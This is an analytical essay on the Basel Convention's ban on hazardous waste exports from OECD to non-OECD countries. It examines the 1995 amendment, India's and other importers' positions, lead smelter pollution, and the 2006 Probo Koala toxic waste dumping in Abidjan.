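The Basel Convention Conference of the Parties' *Decision II/12* (1994) opens by recalling the G-77's request for a total ban. The Parties prohibited hazardous waste exports from OECD to non-OECD states, immediately for final disposal and from 31 December 1997 for recycling. Until then, a non-OECD state without an import ban could still accept waste for recycling, but it was supposed to tell the Secretariat which wastes it would take, how much, how they would be recycled, and where the residues would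 go. After 1997, the ban would apply even if the importing government consented.

### The Dakar workshop and the amendment of 1995

Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment* recounts that opponents soon argued the decision was not legally binding unless the Parties wrote it into the treaty. Opponents also looked for allies among the importers. Puckett reports that Australia sent diplomats to India, South Korea, the Philippines, Malaysia, South Africa, Japan and China to discuss waste trade arrangements. He also quotes a leaked memo in which the US State Department welcomed signs of concern among trade and industry officials in Senegal, whose delegation had helped lead the campaign for the ban. According to the memo, a Senegalese business body was ready to provide $150,000 for a seminar on the ban's effects.

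A workshop on the decision took place in Dakar, Senegal, in March 1995. According to Puckett, many industrialists attended, but the only government representative who spoke against the ban was from Germany. Some participants wrongly believed that the decision covered clean scrap metal, paper and textiles. Denmark offered to host talks on defining hazardous waste more precisely, and the Nordic countries proposed a formal amendment the same month.

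The third meeting opened in Geneva in September 1995, with Kante as its president. The Basel Convention Secretariat's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting of the Conference* (1995) records that many representatives strongly supported a ban covering both disposal and recycling. Some wanted it to cover disposal only, and a few thought an amendment on recycling premature. Greenpeace urged delegates to reject any compromise and vote if they had to. Industry groups replied that some countries could recycle hazardous waste safely, and that many workers would lose jobs they could not replace if a ban passed.

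Puckett says that India, Brazil, the Philippines and South Korea now argued against the ban, and that about 30 Indian industrialists came wearing badges that read "Recycle Now". The official report is milder, at least about the end of the meeting. It records that the Philippines supported the amendment, and that Brazil supported putting the whole 1994 decision into the Convention, provided the Parties quickly settled what counted as hazardous. It includes no Indian statement on the outcome.

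The Parties adopted the amendment, decision III/1, by consensus on 22 September, but several delegations immediately qualified their agreement. Canada accepted the case for banning exports for final disposal but said it could not consider ratifying until the technical group had clarified the definitions. Australia took a similar position and called the amendment a "half-measure" that did nothing about poor countries' own waste. Russia objected that the final wording was broader than the draft it had received and declared that it was not bound by the amendment. South Korea asked the other Parties to respect the importing country's sovereign right. Costa Rica reserved its position because it wanted the ban to cover waste that only national laws class as hazardous.

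Setiawan thinks the Parties reached consensus partly because they had put off the hardest questions. A technical group would decide which recyclable wastes were hazardous, and some states hoped that separate agreements under Article 11 of the Convention would still let them trade.

### Three reasons for a ban

The preamble's reason for the ban is the high risk of unsound management. Someone who accepts it can still think that every importing government consented freely, honestly and with full information, because consent does not give a country the means to manage waste safely. The reason does imply that consent is an unreliable safeguard, since there would be little need for a ban if governments agreed only to shipments their plants could handle. The preamble's reason is close to the capacity objection, and it is the one the delegates gave most clearly. Nesiah spoke of countries that could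 not cope, and Canada conceded that many countries might lack the technical ability to manage hazardous waste.

Puckett makes the more radical argument that the consent was bought or forced. He describes poor people choosing "poison over poverty" because starvation kills faster than cancer. He also cites Gianfranco Ambrosini, an Italian waste trader who said on Swiss television, on the eve of the Convention's signing, that getting one official's signature would be no problem compared with his other obstacles. Of the three reasons for the ban, only this one, which combines the poverty and corruption objections, requires the consent itself to be defective. The Parties did not adopt it, and neither the 1994 decision nor the amendment's preamble mentions need, debt or bribery.

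A third argument is that a factory in Germany has less reason to reduce its waste if it can send it abroad cheaply. Basel Action Network's *The Basel Ban Amendment* (2000) makes this the main justification for the ban and quotes an OECD study to the effect that restricting disposal options raises the cost of producing waste. The group argues that the ban would be right even if every country had identical technology, because the Convention obliges states to minimise their waste and, as far as possible, to deal with it at home. This argument does not depend on doubts about importers' consent, so it would apply even if the importing country were rich, expert and incorruptible.

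The argument that exporting waste weakens the incentive to produce less of it does not explain well why the ban covers only exports from OECD to non-OECD countries. A German factory can also get rid of its waste by exporting it to another OECD country, which the ban permits. Campaigners answer that the difference in costs is steepest between OECD countries and the rest, so closing that route removes the strongest incentive to export. This is plausible for landfill but less convincing for recycling, because a lead-acid battery eventually wears out whether or not a smelter abroad will buy it, and exporting countries argued that recycling left less waste to bury.

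Puckett offers one piece of evidence for the effect on producers. After Germany banned the burning of hazardous waste at sea in 1990, its industry's use of halogenated solvents fell from 180,000 tonnes in 1989 to 50,000 in 1992. But he also reports that German waste exports rose every year from 1988 until 1993. Since solvent use fell even as more waste was being exported, something besides restrictions on disposal seems to have contributed to the fall.

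### Why importers might ask for a ban

The G-77 requested the ban and most rich countries resisted it, so it was not a clear case of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. It would have been one if the OECD countries had imposed the ban on unwilling importers to protect them from their own mistakes. A government that asks a supplier not to sell it something is limiting itself, even if one of its own ministers later places an order.

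Such a government can ban imports without the supplier's help, but a joint ban can give it more protection. In an invented example, a trader offers two neighbouring states waste that would do $30 of harm a tonne in either. Each state's trade ministry counts only $10 of the harm, because the rest will fall on villagers years later. The trader can use each ministry's offer to bargain down the other until one accepts little more than $10 a tonne, and that country then loses almost $20 on every tonne. Neither government knows in advance whose ministry will accept, so both have reason to agree beforehand that neither may take the waste.

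A national import ban would help, but a ministry could press for its repeal when money ran short. Waste that one state turned away might also go to a neighbouring state and come back across the border by truck or river. If the exporting country must refuse to export the waste, the trader gains nothing by lobbying ministries in either state.

The example depends on ministries ignoring part of the harm. If both counted the full $30, competition would push the price down to about $30 and the winner would break even. Undercutting alone would then be a reason to agree on a minimum price, as oil exporters have tried to do, but not to ban the trade. The case for self-restraint therefore depends partly on who consents on a country's behalf, as the corruption objection does, even where nobody takes a bribe.

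The approaches to Senegal and to Australia's trading partners suggest this worry was reasonable. Opponents of the ban tried to deal with governments one at a time, and in Senegal they noticed a difference between the officials who went to Basel meetings and those who handled trade. The trade officials may have been right about their country's interests, but the G-77 had grounds for rejecting the EU's proposed list, which would have let exporters focus on whichever government seemed most likely to sign up.

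### What the movement of the trade shows

According to the self-restraint argument, traders will go to other countries when some close their ports, and Puckett describes this happening. After African states made clear they would not take the waste, traders turned to South America and the Caribbean. As import bans spread there, the Berlin Wall fell and western waste began to reach Poland, Romania, Russia and their neighbours. Greenpeace documented 338 exports to Eastern Europe before 1994, 215 of them from Germany. Eastern European governments then passed their own bans, and by 1997 almost all the trade that campaigners could easily observe was going to Asia. Southeast Asian parliamentarians had called for a regional ban at a 1993 meeting, but no ban resulted.

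The sequence fits the prediction and explains why a government might prefer a general ban to separate national ones, but it does not show that each closure caused the next move. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, a month before the Lomé agreement and more than a year before the Bamako Convention. Eastern Europe was close to Germany, cheap and newly open, so German waste would probably have gone there even if every African port had stayed open. Puckett gives no yearly totals by region that could separate the effect of closures in Africa from the effect of Eastern Europe's opening.

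Asia is a harder case for the argument. Most of the remaining trade was in metal and plastic waste, and some Asian firms wanted the material enough to send lobbyists to Geneva. They were buying a raw material, whereas Guinea-Bissau would have been paid to let waste be buried on its land. Some of the waste may have gone to Asia because other regions had refused it, and some because Asian industry was growing and needed metal.

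There is also little evidence that governments undercut one another. The low price Benin accepted in 1988 suggests they did, but a series of falling bids would be much better evidence, and neither Puckett nor Greenpeace's counts provide one. The evidence that traders moved on to other countries is stronger than the evidence that importers drove the price down by competing.

### The states that had not asked

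The countries that asked for the ban, however many there were, could give up only their own claim to be consulted. Germany respects Senegal's choice when it stops sending waste there at Senegal's request, but that request does not justify refusing to export to India if India wants to keep deciding for itself. Joining the 1995 consensus was also not the same as asking for the ban, since delegations that expected to lose a vote had reason to go along and record their reservations afterwards.

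An importing state that opposed the ban could not avoid its effects by declining to accept it. Russia declared that it was not bound, but exporting states that accepted the ban would still have to refuse to send it waste. The ban is therefore self-restraint for the states that asked for it but an outside restriction on the others.

Supporters could reply that an exception for willing importers would have undone the ban. Basel Action Network argues that a country free to opt out would become the next target and face the same economic pressure that had made the consent procedure fail. This argument is serious for countries in Guinea-Bissau's position, whose governments might opt out because they were desperate. It is weaker for a large country with an established recycling industry, unless its imports harm its neighbours or are smuggled to them.

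A German authority could still have good reasons to refuse India. Shue's argument about people who were not parties to the deal applies to the smelter's neighbours, and protecting them from its owner is not paternalism. Germany may also decide that its firms ought to deal with their own waste. But these reasons depend on what happens at the smelter and what Germany owes, so the G-77's vote count does not strengthen them.

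South Korea's case shows that the dividing line between OECD and non-OECD countries matched such reasons only loosely. In September 1995 South Korea was outside the OECD and defended the importer's right to choose. It joined the following year, so the ban was no longer an obstacle to other OECD members exporting waste to its recycling plants.

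## India and other importers that wanted to keep deciding for themselves

Indian recyclers wanted the same freedom South Korea had defended in 1995, and Business Standard's *Battle Of The Scrapheap* set out their case in September 1997. A round table of the Confederation of Indian Industry had concluded that developing countries should have the right to choose which wastes to import, provided they could process them soundly. The round table accepted a ban on waste sent for final disposal but opposed one on waste sent for recycling.

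This demand rests on the most serious objection to the ban, that it overrides governments able to judge their own interests. India in the 1990s was a democracy with an environment ministry, independent courts and its own nuclear laboratories. Its recyclers also paid for the waste they imported. On this view, if the Indian government decided that the country was better off with a cargo of zinc ash, a German official should not have to stop it.

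Protecting a smelter's neighbours from its owner is not paternalism, but someone has to weigh their health against the smelter's jobs. Indian voters can remove their own ministers for doing this badly, but not German officials. A defender of the ban therefore has to show either that Indian institutions could not correct bad decisions or that Germany has its own reasons not to take part in the trade.

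### India's change of position

India had asked rich countries in 1992 to keep their waste, and it joined the consensus for a ban in March 1994. According to Leonard and Rispens (1996), in *Exposing the Recycling Hoax*, India changed its mind in the weeks before the September 1995 meeting, when the government announced it was reconsidering. The environment minister, Kamal Nath, said India did not oppose the movement of waste if the recipient had the right equipment and process. Officials at his ministry reported that American and Australian representatives had urged them in person to drop their support for the ban.

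India's own recyclers wanted what the lobbyists wanted, so the lobbying does not show that India was acting on someone else's behalf. But Indians disagreed among themselves. On 18 September a lawyer for the environmental activist Vandana Shiva asked the Supreme Court to order an end to hazardous waste imports. A new environment minister took office the next day, and on 22 September he met protesters who wanted India to support the ban. Leonard and Rispens say that the Indian delegation stopped opposing it on the 23rd. But the Parties adopted the amendment on the 22nd, so either one of these dates is wrong or the protest came too late to matter.

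### What the waste was worth to Indian recyclers

Indian firms could pay about $700 a tonne for zinc ash when European buyers paid $475, according to Business Standard. *Heavy Burden*, a study for Greenpeace (Morzaria and Jayaraman 1997), reports that Indian importers paid $180 a tonne for battery waste, twice the average European price. In 1996–97 Indian smelters made 40,926 tonnes of lead from scrap and 28,812 from ore, so scrap supplied 59%. Most of India's lead went into vehicle batteries, and the industry expected demand to grow by about 10% a year.

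Recyclers attributed their higher bids to cheap labour. G. C. Kanunga, who ran a metals company, predicted that if India lost access to scrap, the price of scrap would fall, rich countries would build up their own recycling industries, and India would have to buy finished metal from them. On this view, the ban protected industry in the countries that had to stop exporting.

Morzaria and Jayaraman thought Indian firms could outbid Europeans because they left their neighbours and workers to bear the harm from pollution. A British lead smelter had recently spent £10 million on improvements, 40% of it on pollution control. Both explanations could be true, and one could test them by checking whether an Indian plant with proper controls could still pay $700. One Indian manufacturer, M. R. Garg, told Business Standard that he could recover lead from imported batteries in the cleanest way available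 and still make a profit, but the two companies Greenpeace examined were not working that way.

### The record of harm

Ministry officials named Bharat Zinc, outside Bhopal, when asked for an example of a plant that recycled imported waste safely. One official said that the plant's imports averaged 90% zinc and that no toxic residue went to land. Leonard and Rispens visited twice in 1995 and saw people handling the waste without gloves or proper masks, and residue lying in old drums and in open, flooded pits. Scientists at Exeter University found 60 to 83% zinc and up to 4% lead in samples of the imported waste.

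The plant did not recover lead, so any lead in the waste stayed in the residue or escaped. Its director said that the plant processed 15,000 tonnes of waste a year and that the waste was 0.03% lead, which would be 4.5 tonnes of lead. At the 3% that the samples suggest, there would be 450 tonnes. Leonard and Rispens probably overestimate the pollution by counting all 450 tonnes, because some of the lead would have stayed in the drums. The company denied dumping residue at its site, though it also told a German supplier that it had a licensed landfill for its solid waste.

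The evidence about Indian Lead is stronger because some of it comes from an Indian state laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. The company had smelters near Calcutta and in Thane, outside Mumbai, and Morzaria and Jayaraman cite the centre's study of the Thane smelter. In the nearest housing colony, lead in the air averaged nearly 11 times the national limit for industrial areas. Some children living close by had 23.4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and researchers had already linked 10 micrograms per decilitre to impaired mental development. Wastewater that Greenpeace sampled from the Calcutta plant contained 615 times the lead that Indian standards allowed. Workers said the company gave them protective gear only when outsiders came to inspect.

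India was much better at assessing waste than at managing it. Its scientists could measure lead in children's blood, so the country could also test a load of battery scrap. But the ministry presented Bharat Zinc as a model. In 1995 it gave that company and one other permission to import 7,500 tonnes of zinc waste, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha's *Import of Recyclable Waste* (1996). The rules required the authorities to examine each case on its merits and check that the plant could handle the waste soundly.

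Much of the trade may have bypassed this procedure altogether. The same answer puts imports, mainly of zinc ash and residue, at 47,868 tonnes for the ten months to January 1996. Some of this may not have counted as hazardous under Indian rules, so the gap does not prove that most of it was illegal. The lead imports are harder to excuse. The Delhi High Court banned toxic waste imports in April 1996. Morzaria and Jayaraman found that, between that month and the following February, more than 38 companies imported more than 15,000 tonnes of lead and battery waste without a proper licence.

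Stopping the imports would not have cleaned up the smelters, which could have gone on melting Indian batteries. Small domestic operators were also dangerous. In 1994, lead from a group of 23 unlicensed smelters killed cattle in a village near New Delhi. But Indian Lead imported about 1,950 tonnes of lead waste and scrap in eleven months, and importing less would probably have meant less lead in Thane. The ban was a crude way to deal with poor enforcement, but the Indian government was not using a better one.

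### Why India has not ratified

In February 1998, at the Parties' fourth meeting in Kuching, Malaysia, India announced that it was taking steps to ratify the Ban Amendment. A minister confirmed this in the Rajya Sabha's *Ratification of amendment to the Basel Ban* (1998). At the same meeting, the Parties addressed part of the recyclers' complaint by adopting a list of wastes that are normally free to trade, including clean lead scrap and zinc ash without hazardous properties.

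India still did not ratify. Marcoux and Urpelainen (2012) report in *Capacity, not constraints* that Indian officials have said openly that ending the trade would not be in the country's interest, and they connect this with India's large shipbreaking industry. Old ships often contain asbestos and toxic oils. In 2005 Denmark asked India to send back a ship, the *Riky*, that had reached the breaking yards at Alang. The Indian ministry refused, saying that a ship was not waste under the Convention and that inspectors had found no hazardous cargo. Basel Action Network (2005) objected that the danger was in the ship's structure.

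Concern for recycling also appears in Oneindia's *NGOs flay India's stand at UN conference on hazardous waste* (2008), which lists India with the United States, Japan and Canada as opponents of the ban at that year's meeting in Bali. At the 2017 meeting, an Indian delegate called the ban contrary to the circular economy, the idea of keeping materials in use instead of throwing them away. Krishna (2022), in *Why India must ratify Ban amendment to Basel Convention on Hazardous Waste*, answers that India barely had the laboratories and treatment plants to deal with imported waste, or even its own.

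India's refusal to ratify is odd, because it would give up very little by ratifying. Whether or not India ratifies, Germany must refuse to send it hazardous waste and Japan may send it. Before 2019 India's refusal helped to delay the ban, since the amendment needed ratifications from states that had been Parties in 1995. Now refusing is mainly a way of rejecting the principle. Counterview (2020) reports that Toxics Link, a Delhi environmental group, thinks India also loses a leading role in the negotiations by refusing.

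India's own institutions have restricted the trade, though slowly. Some time after 2000, the environment ministry told Parliament that it had allowed no imports of lead waste or scrap batteries for five years, though it still allowed zinc ash. In July 2012 the Supreme Court ended Shiva's case after 17 years and told the government to ban hazardous waste imports, according to Down To Earth's *Supreme Court wants hazardous waste rules aligned with Basel Convention*. Toxics Link's *Factsheet on Basel Ban amendment and its implications for India* (2020) finds that India still had no such ban eight years later, although it had prohibited imports of solid plastic waste in 2019. Indians could challenge their government's consent and win, but getting officials to act on the result was much harder, and the case took too long to protect a child growing up beside the Thane smelter.

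### What eight governments wanted

The Philippines has not ratified either. Gutierrez (2014), in *International Environmental Justice on Hold*, writes that critics often cite the Philippines as a country whose recycling industry the ban could damage. Brazil accepted the ban only in March 2023, when doing so was as small a burden for Brazil as it would be for India.

Marcoux and Urpelainen, two political scientists, argue in the *Review of International Organizations* that activists in rich countries wanted a ban, while governments in poor countries never much wanted one and instead sought help controlling a trade they hoped to profit from. They tested this on eight countries. Four had joined the Convention but not the ban: India and South Africa, which were regional powers, and Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines, where hazardous waste was a major political issue. Kenya, Chile and Egypt had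 ratified the ban and so seemed to contradict the theory. Australia was a special case because it was an exporter that opposed the global ban but supported a regional one for the Pacific islands.

| Country | What the study found | Ratified the ban by April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| India | Wanted to keep importing, partly for shipbreaking | No |
| South Africa | Officials said they preferred to keep importing | Yes, 2016 |
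| Philippines | Cut tariffs on waste in a 2006 trade deal with Japan and resisted activists' calls to ratify | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Took part in a large training programme but resisted pressure to ratify | Yes, 2013 |
| Kenya | Ratified after domestic pressure, including from the Nobel laureate Wangari Maathai | Yes, 2009 |
| Chile | Ratified while applying to join the OECD | Yes, 2009 |
| Egypt | Feared an accident with waste in the Suez Canal | Yes, 2004 |
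| Australia | Profited from exports but did not want to pay for clean-ups on nearby islands | No |

Marcoux and Urpelainen also ran a statistical test on countries outside the OECD and the EU. A country whose bureaucracy was one standard deviation better than another's was about 25% less likely to ratify the Basel Convention at any given time. Weak states joined sooner, presumably because the consent procedure requires exporters to identify the waste and the Convention promises technical help. The researchers found no such pattern for the Ban Amendment, which offers little such help. They conclude that governments valued better regulatory capacity more than a blanket ban.

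This is good evidence that poor states wanted the Convention's help. It is weaker evidence that they did not want the ban, because a government may want both better inspectors and fewer shipments to inspect, and it may want the ban without ratifying it. Senegal's delegates led the campaign for the ban in 1994, yet Basel Action Network's table shows that neither Senegal nor Guinea-Bissau has ratified it. An importing state gets the ban's protection when exporters ratify, so it can easily put off its own ratification. Two of the study's four holdouts have since joined, and the table now includes about 65 ratifying states outside Annex VII.

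### Repairing consent instead

If governments mainly wanted help with regulation, improving the consent procedure would make sense. The legal scholar Lisa Widawsky argued in "In My Backyard" (2008) that allowing the trade with developing countries could serve environmental justice better than forbidding it. In "Beyond the Ban" (2009), Alan Andrews also looked for safeguards other than prohibition.

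Gutierrez supports the ban, but his criticisms of the procedure are a useful list of what to fix in it. The Convention prescribes no method for checking whether a foreign plant is adequate and names no independent body to do it. Its technical guidelines do not bind governments. The procedure also does nothing about officials who sell their consent or governments that give it because they need the money.

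Independent checks and binding standards might have been enough at Bharat Zinc. An inspector with a laboratory would have found the lead that the director said was barely present, giving the German authorities grounds to stop the shipments. Inspections could also make a bribed official's approval less dangerous, though a government that badly needed money might still accept unfair terms even if the plant was sound.

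Puckett doubted that even the technical part would work. A country's capacity depends not only on its furnaces but also on enforcement, liability law, worker protection and public access to information. He expected governments to settle on a low standard that nobody could impose. These difficulties call for a demanding test but do not show that one is impossible. The European Union has since adopted a rule for testing countries one by one.

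### OECD membership as a test

The ban avoids such judgements by relying on membership of the OECD or the EU, which is a rough guide to whose consent deserves trust. Singapore is richer than most OECD members, but Germany may not send it hazardous waste. Germany may accept Mexico's consent because Mexico has been in the OECD since 1994. Yet *Hazardous Trade?* (2013), a report by the Commission for Environmental Cooperation of Canada, Mexico and the United States, found that Mexico's rules for recycling lead batteries had significant gaps and fell furthest short of American standards.

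Some excluded states soon asked to join Annex VII. Israel and Monaco made formal requests before the Kuching meeting, and Slovenia made one there. India Environment Portal's *The way of all waste* (1998) gives their reasons. Israel had recyclers that depended on hazardous waste, and Slovenia had a battery recycling plant too large for its own supply of old batteries. Monaco said it was in the same position as Liechtenstein, which the Parties had included in 1995.

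Chile proposed working out criteria for admission to the annex, and Denmark, South Africa, the Philippines, Brazil, Argentina and Malaysia supported the idea. India said little in public but privately favoured studying the criteria. Arab states, with support from several African ones, feared that one country after another would ask to join until the ban meant nothing. Their slogan was "No study. No criteria. No additions." When Saudi Arabia suggested a vote, the EU and its allies backed down, and the Parties left the annex unchanged until the ban came into force.

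Puckett replied to the applicants that the dividing line was meant to make the countries that produced most of the toxic waste deal with their own. He argued that technical capacity had never been the reason for the line, and that no country had an adequate technical solution for such waste.

This reply answers Israel's claim that its plants were good enough, but making it means giving up the reason the Parties wrote into the amendment, the risk that importers would manage the waste badly. It is also hard to reconcile with a rule that lets German firms send their waste to Mexico. The reply works better as a claim about what rich states owe than as a defence of this particular list, and that claim can be made without accusing India of judging badly.

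Annex VII refers to members of the OECD and the EU without naming the countries or giving a date. The natural reading is that a state enters the annex when it joins either organisation, without any amendment to the annex. Puckett seems to have read it this way in 1997, because his list of OECD countries includes South Korea and Poland, which had joined the year before. The text does not expressly rule out a reading that fixes the membership as it stood in 1995.

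On the natural reading, Slovenia joined the annex in 2004 by entering the EU, and Israel joined in 2010 by entering the OECD. Neither had to pass a test of how it handled waste. Israel benefited in particular, because other members of the annex may now send it hazardous waste if it consents. It has not ratified the ban, so the ban does not oblige it to stop its own exports to poorer countries. Monaco ratified the ban in 2013 but remains outside the annex.

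When South Korea joined the OECD, it became the main OECD source of the lead waste shipped to India, a trade that Indian courts were trying to stop. By Morzaria and Jayaraman's count, it sent India more than 7,000 tonnes of lead ash, dross and scrap between April 1996 and January 1997, far more than any other OECD country.

The ban does not cover trade between states outside the annex. Morzaria and Jayaraman counted more than 3,000 tonnes of lead and battery waste that reached India from Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates, and suspected that some of it had started in OECD countries. Singapore may still send batteries to India if India consents, but Germany may not, even though the lead from either country would do the same damage in Thane.

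### Malaysia's refusal

In 1997 Business Standard wrote that the ban could hurt countries without mines of their own, naming Malaysia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Kenya and Nigeria. Malaysia, Kenya and Nigeria have since ratified it. Malaysia did so in October 2001, although it had supported criteria for joining Annex VII three years earlier. It remained a large importer of waste, including electronic waste.

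In February 2026 Malaysia began enforcing a full ban on electronic waste imports. Its anti-corruption commission announced the ban while investigating senior environment officials over their oversight of the trade. The new rule took away the environment department's power to grant exemptions. Like supporters of the Basel ban, Malaysia had concluded that it was safer not to let an official approve each import.

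Malaysia's decision is evidence against the idea that poorer importers cannot refuse waste unless rich states do it for them. It also supports leaving the choice to governments like India's, which could adopt the same rule. It is weaker evidence about a state as poor as Guinea-Bissau was in 1988, because Malaysia has a large industrial economy and can more easily do without the income. Banning waste by law is also easier than keeping it out, as the Delhi High Court's order showed. Because the United States has not joined the Convention, Malaysian customs officers have to find the American containers themselves.

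## The Abidjan dumping of 2006: weak capacity and corruption

Côte d'Ivoire also had a ban on hazardous waste imports, because it had joined the Bamako Convention in 1994. In August 2006, however, trucks dumped 528 cubic metres of toxic waste around Abidjan, the country's largest city. The waste came from the *Probo Koala*, a tanker chartered by the commodity trader Trafigura. Widawsky saw the case as conclusive evidence that the Basel Convention had failed to protect poor countries. It is less clear what the case shows about consent, because nobody followed the consent procedure.

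### From Amsterdam to Abidjan

In late 2005 Trafigura decided to buy coker naphtha, a cheap and dirty petroleum product, and blend it into motor fuel. It first had to wash out sulphur compounds with caustic soda, which left a toxic residue. Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands' *The Toxic Truth* (2012) traces the washing from the United Arab Emirates to Tunisia, where a gas leak in March 2006 left employees struggling to breathe and the authorities stopped the work a month later. Trafigura then washed three more shipments on board the *Probo Koala* in the Mediterranean. Company emails that emerged in a London court case show that it knew beforehand the residue would be hazardous and hard to dispose of. In April 2006 it approached Gibraltar, Italy, Malta and France, but none could take the waste.

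On 2 July Amsterdam Port Services (APS), a firm that handles ships' waste, began pumping the residue onto a barge. The smell was so strong that APS tested a sample. The waste was full of mercaptans, which are foul-smelling sulphur compounds, and was far too polluting for APS to handle with its permits and equipment. It would have to go to Rotterdam for treatment. According to Cox, APS raised its price from about €30 a cubic metre to between €600 and €900. Ibeanu (2009), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* for the UN Human Rights Council, reports a rise from €20 to €900, and Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands report one from €27 to €1,000. Trafigura refused to pay, and on 5 July APS pumped the waste back on board.

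Ibeanu reports that the ship then unloaded 3,300 tons of gasoline at the Estonian port of Paldiski between 9 and 13 July and took on about 26,000 tons for West Africa. Estonian inspectors also checked the ship and let it leave with the waste. Cox writes that Estonia refused to let the ship into the port, but this seems to be wrong.

Three attempts to dispose of the waste in Nigeria failed in August. On 17 August Trafigura told its Ivorian subsidiary, Puma Energy, that the ship was coming to Abidjan. The next day a shipping agent introduced Puma's head to Compagnie Tommy, which had held its operating licence for five weeks. Tommy offered to take ordinary ship's waste for $30 a cubic metre and chemical waste for $35. The chemical rate was about €27, roughly what APS had asked before it knew what the waste was. Disposing of the whole load would cost about $18,500, whereas treating it in the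 Netherlands would have cost €317,000 to €528,000.

Tommy's handwritten contract did not mention treatment. On the night of 19 August, trucks hired by Tommy began emptying the waste at Akouédo, an open-air city dump. After the dump closed because of the smell, the drivers left the rest at about 18 places around Abidjan.

### Illness, deaths and money

Ibeanu's report cites official estimates of 15 deaths, 69 hospitalizations and more than 108,000 medical consultations. The health ministry counted 34,408 confirmed cases of exposure and 63,296 probable ones. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in *LIDHO and Others v. Republic of Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), put the number of deaths at 17 or more, while Cox puts it at up to 12.

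Trafigura disputes that the waste killed anyone. It settled a London lawsuit in September 2009 without admitting liability. In a joint statement, the company and the claimants' lawyers said that independent experts had found no link between the waste and any deaths, and that the waste could at worst have caused flu-like symptoms and anxiety. The same month, Ibeanu told UN News (2009) that there was "strong prima facie evidence" of a link to the reported deaths. The joint statement was part of the settlement, and prima facie evidence is not proof. Ivorian courts awarded damages to the families of seven people who had died and rejected four other families' claims for lack of evidence. The number of people who sought treatment is much better established than the number the waste killed.

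In February 2007 Trafigura agreed to pay the Ivorian state 95 billion CFA francs, then about $195 million. Of this, 73 billion was compensation for the state and the victims, and the rest was for the clean-up. The government gave up its right to sue or prosecute, and executives it had jailed for five months left the country. Split equally among 100,000 victims, the 73 billion would have come to about $1,500 each. The state gave the African Court no evidence that it had paid the victims the money.

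The London settlement provided £30 million for about 30,000 claimants, or roughly £1,000 each. An organisation that falsely claimed to represent them gained control of part of the money, and about 6,000 people did not get their share. The president removed a minister in 2012 over his alleged role in the fraud. Some 24,000 of the London claimants seem to have been paid, so the statement in Amnesty International's *Protecting the environment and people’s right to health against actions by corporates* (2024) that just a handful of families received compensation can only be true of awards by Ivorian courts. A later claim in the Netherlands failed because of irregularities in a foundation's data on victims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

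A French company stopped work on the clean-up in February 2007 before finishing it, and a Canadian company took over that July. The government announced in November 2015 that the sites were clean. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2018 that none of the sites exceeded the Ivorian limits above which sites need further treatment, but the African Court found in 2023 that the state had not shown it had cleaned them promptly and effectively.

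### Where someone could have stopped the waste

The Dutch authorities had the best chance to prevent the dumping. The waste was on a barge in Amsterdam, APS and the police had taken samples, and the waste could be treated in Rotterdam. European law already banned exports of hazardous waste to developing countries that were Parties to the Basel Convention, so the Netherlands could not lawfully have sent the waste to Abidjan even with Ivorian consent. Yet after much discussion, the authorities let the ship reload the waste without knowing where it would take it.

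There was confusion about which treaty applied to the waste. The Basel Convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations, such as water used to rinse tanks. Such waste comes under MARPOL, a separate treaty on pollution from ships. Trafigura appears to have presented the residue as routine washings. But refining a cargo at sea is not a normal operation of a ship, and Cox finds that most commentators think the Basel Convention applied once APS had unloaded the waste. It was also hard to say which country the waste came from, since Trafigura had made it at sea. In 2010 a Dutch court convicted Trafigura of illegally exporting the waste and fined it €1 million. The court also convicted a London executive and the ship's captain. An appeal court upheld the company's conviction in 2011.

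According to Cox, Estonian and Nigerian officials had received warnings about the cargo but had no duty to act on them. The Convention requires states to tell others about an accident, but not about a suspicious ship heading their way. On 15 August, four days before the ship reached Abidjan, Dutch police told Trafigura to dispose of the residue as chemical waste and asked for its discharge records. Trafigura executives in London later asked Tommy to change its invoice to show a much higher price.

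The Ivorian authorities could have kept the waste on the ship. The African Court concluded from the parties' submissions that the authorities knew the cargo was industrial chemical waste and let Trafigura unload it on condition that it found a firm to treat it. They did not check that the firm, Tommy, had the skills or equipment. Tchikaya (2023), the only one of eleven judges to dissent, objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya* that the Court gave no details or evidence of the authorisation to unload. The Court cited the state's own written response as well as its opponents, which weakens the objection. On 22 August the Ivorian anti-pollution agency tried to hold the ship for an investigation, but the ship sailed.

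If the majority was right, someone in Abidjan agreed to the unloading, but that agreement was not consent under the Basel Convention because no exporting state had notified Côte d'Ivoire or waited for its written answer. The Bamako Convention would have barred the Ivorian government from accepting the waste in any case. The case is therefore mainly evidence that a state may be unable to enforce a ban in its own port, and much weaker evidence of how Ivorian officials would have answered an honest notification.

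The case also weakens the argument for letting exporting states decide. Dutch officials had better information than anyone in Abidjan and a flat prohibition to apply, yet they let the waste go. Under a ban, officials do not have to judge a foreign treatment plant, but they must still recognise that a liquid is hazardous waste and that it is leaving the country. The Dutch did better afterwards, when their courts convicted Trafigura, while the Ivorian government had given up its power to prosecute.

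### What an authority has to be able to check

The capacity objection concerns assessing waste as well as managing it, and assessing this waste was hard even for APS, a specialist firm in a rich country. The first price APS quoted shows that it relied on the exporter's description. Trafigura says it told APS what the waste was, but a Dutch court did not believe this. APS found out because the waste stank and the firm could test a sample. A less smelly cargo might have passed as ordinary slops. An importing authority that has only the notification is in the same position as APS before the test, however carefully its staff read the file. To give informed consent, the authority needs a sample taken by someone who does not work for the exporter, and a laboratory to analyse it.

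It also has to know what the disposer will do with the waste, which in this case required no laboratory. An official who read Tommy's contract would have seen that it did not provide for treatment, and one who knew the Rotterdam price would have doubted that anyone could treat the waste for $35. But Krueger (1996), in *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, points out that the exporting state only has to confirm that a disposal contract exists, not check its terms. If the importing authority does not read the contract critically either, nobody in government may do so. Someone also has to follow the trucks, since a good contract would not have stopped Tommy's drivers from emptying their loads by the road.

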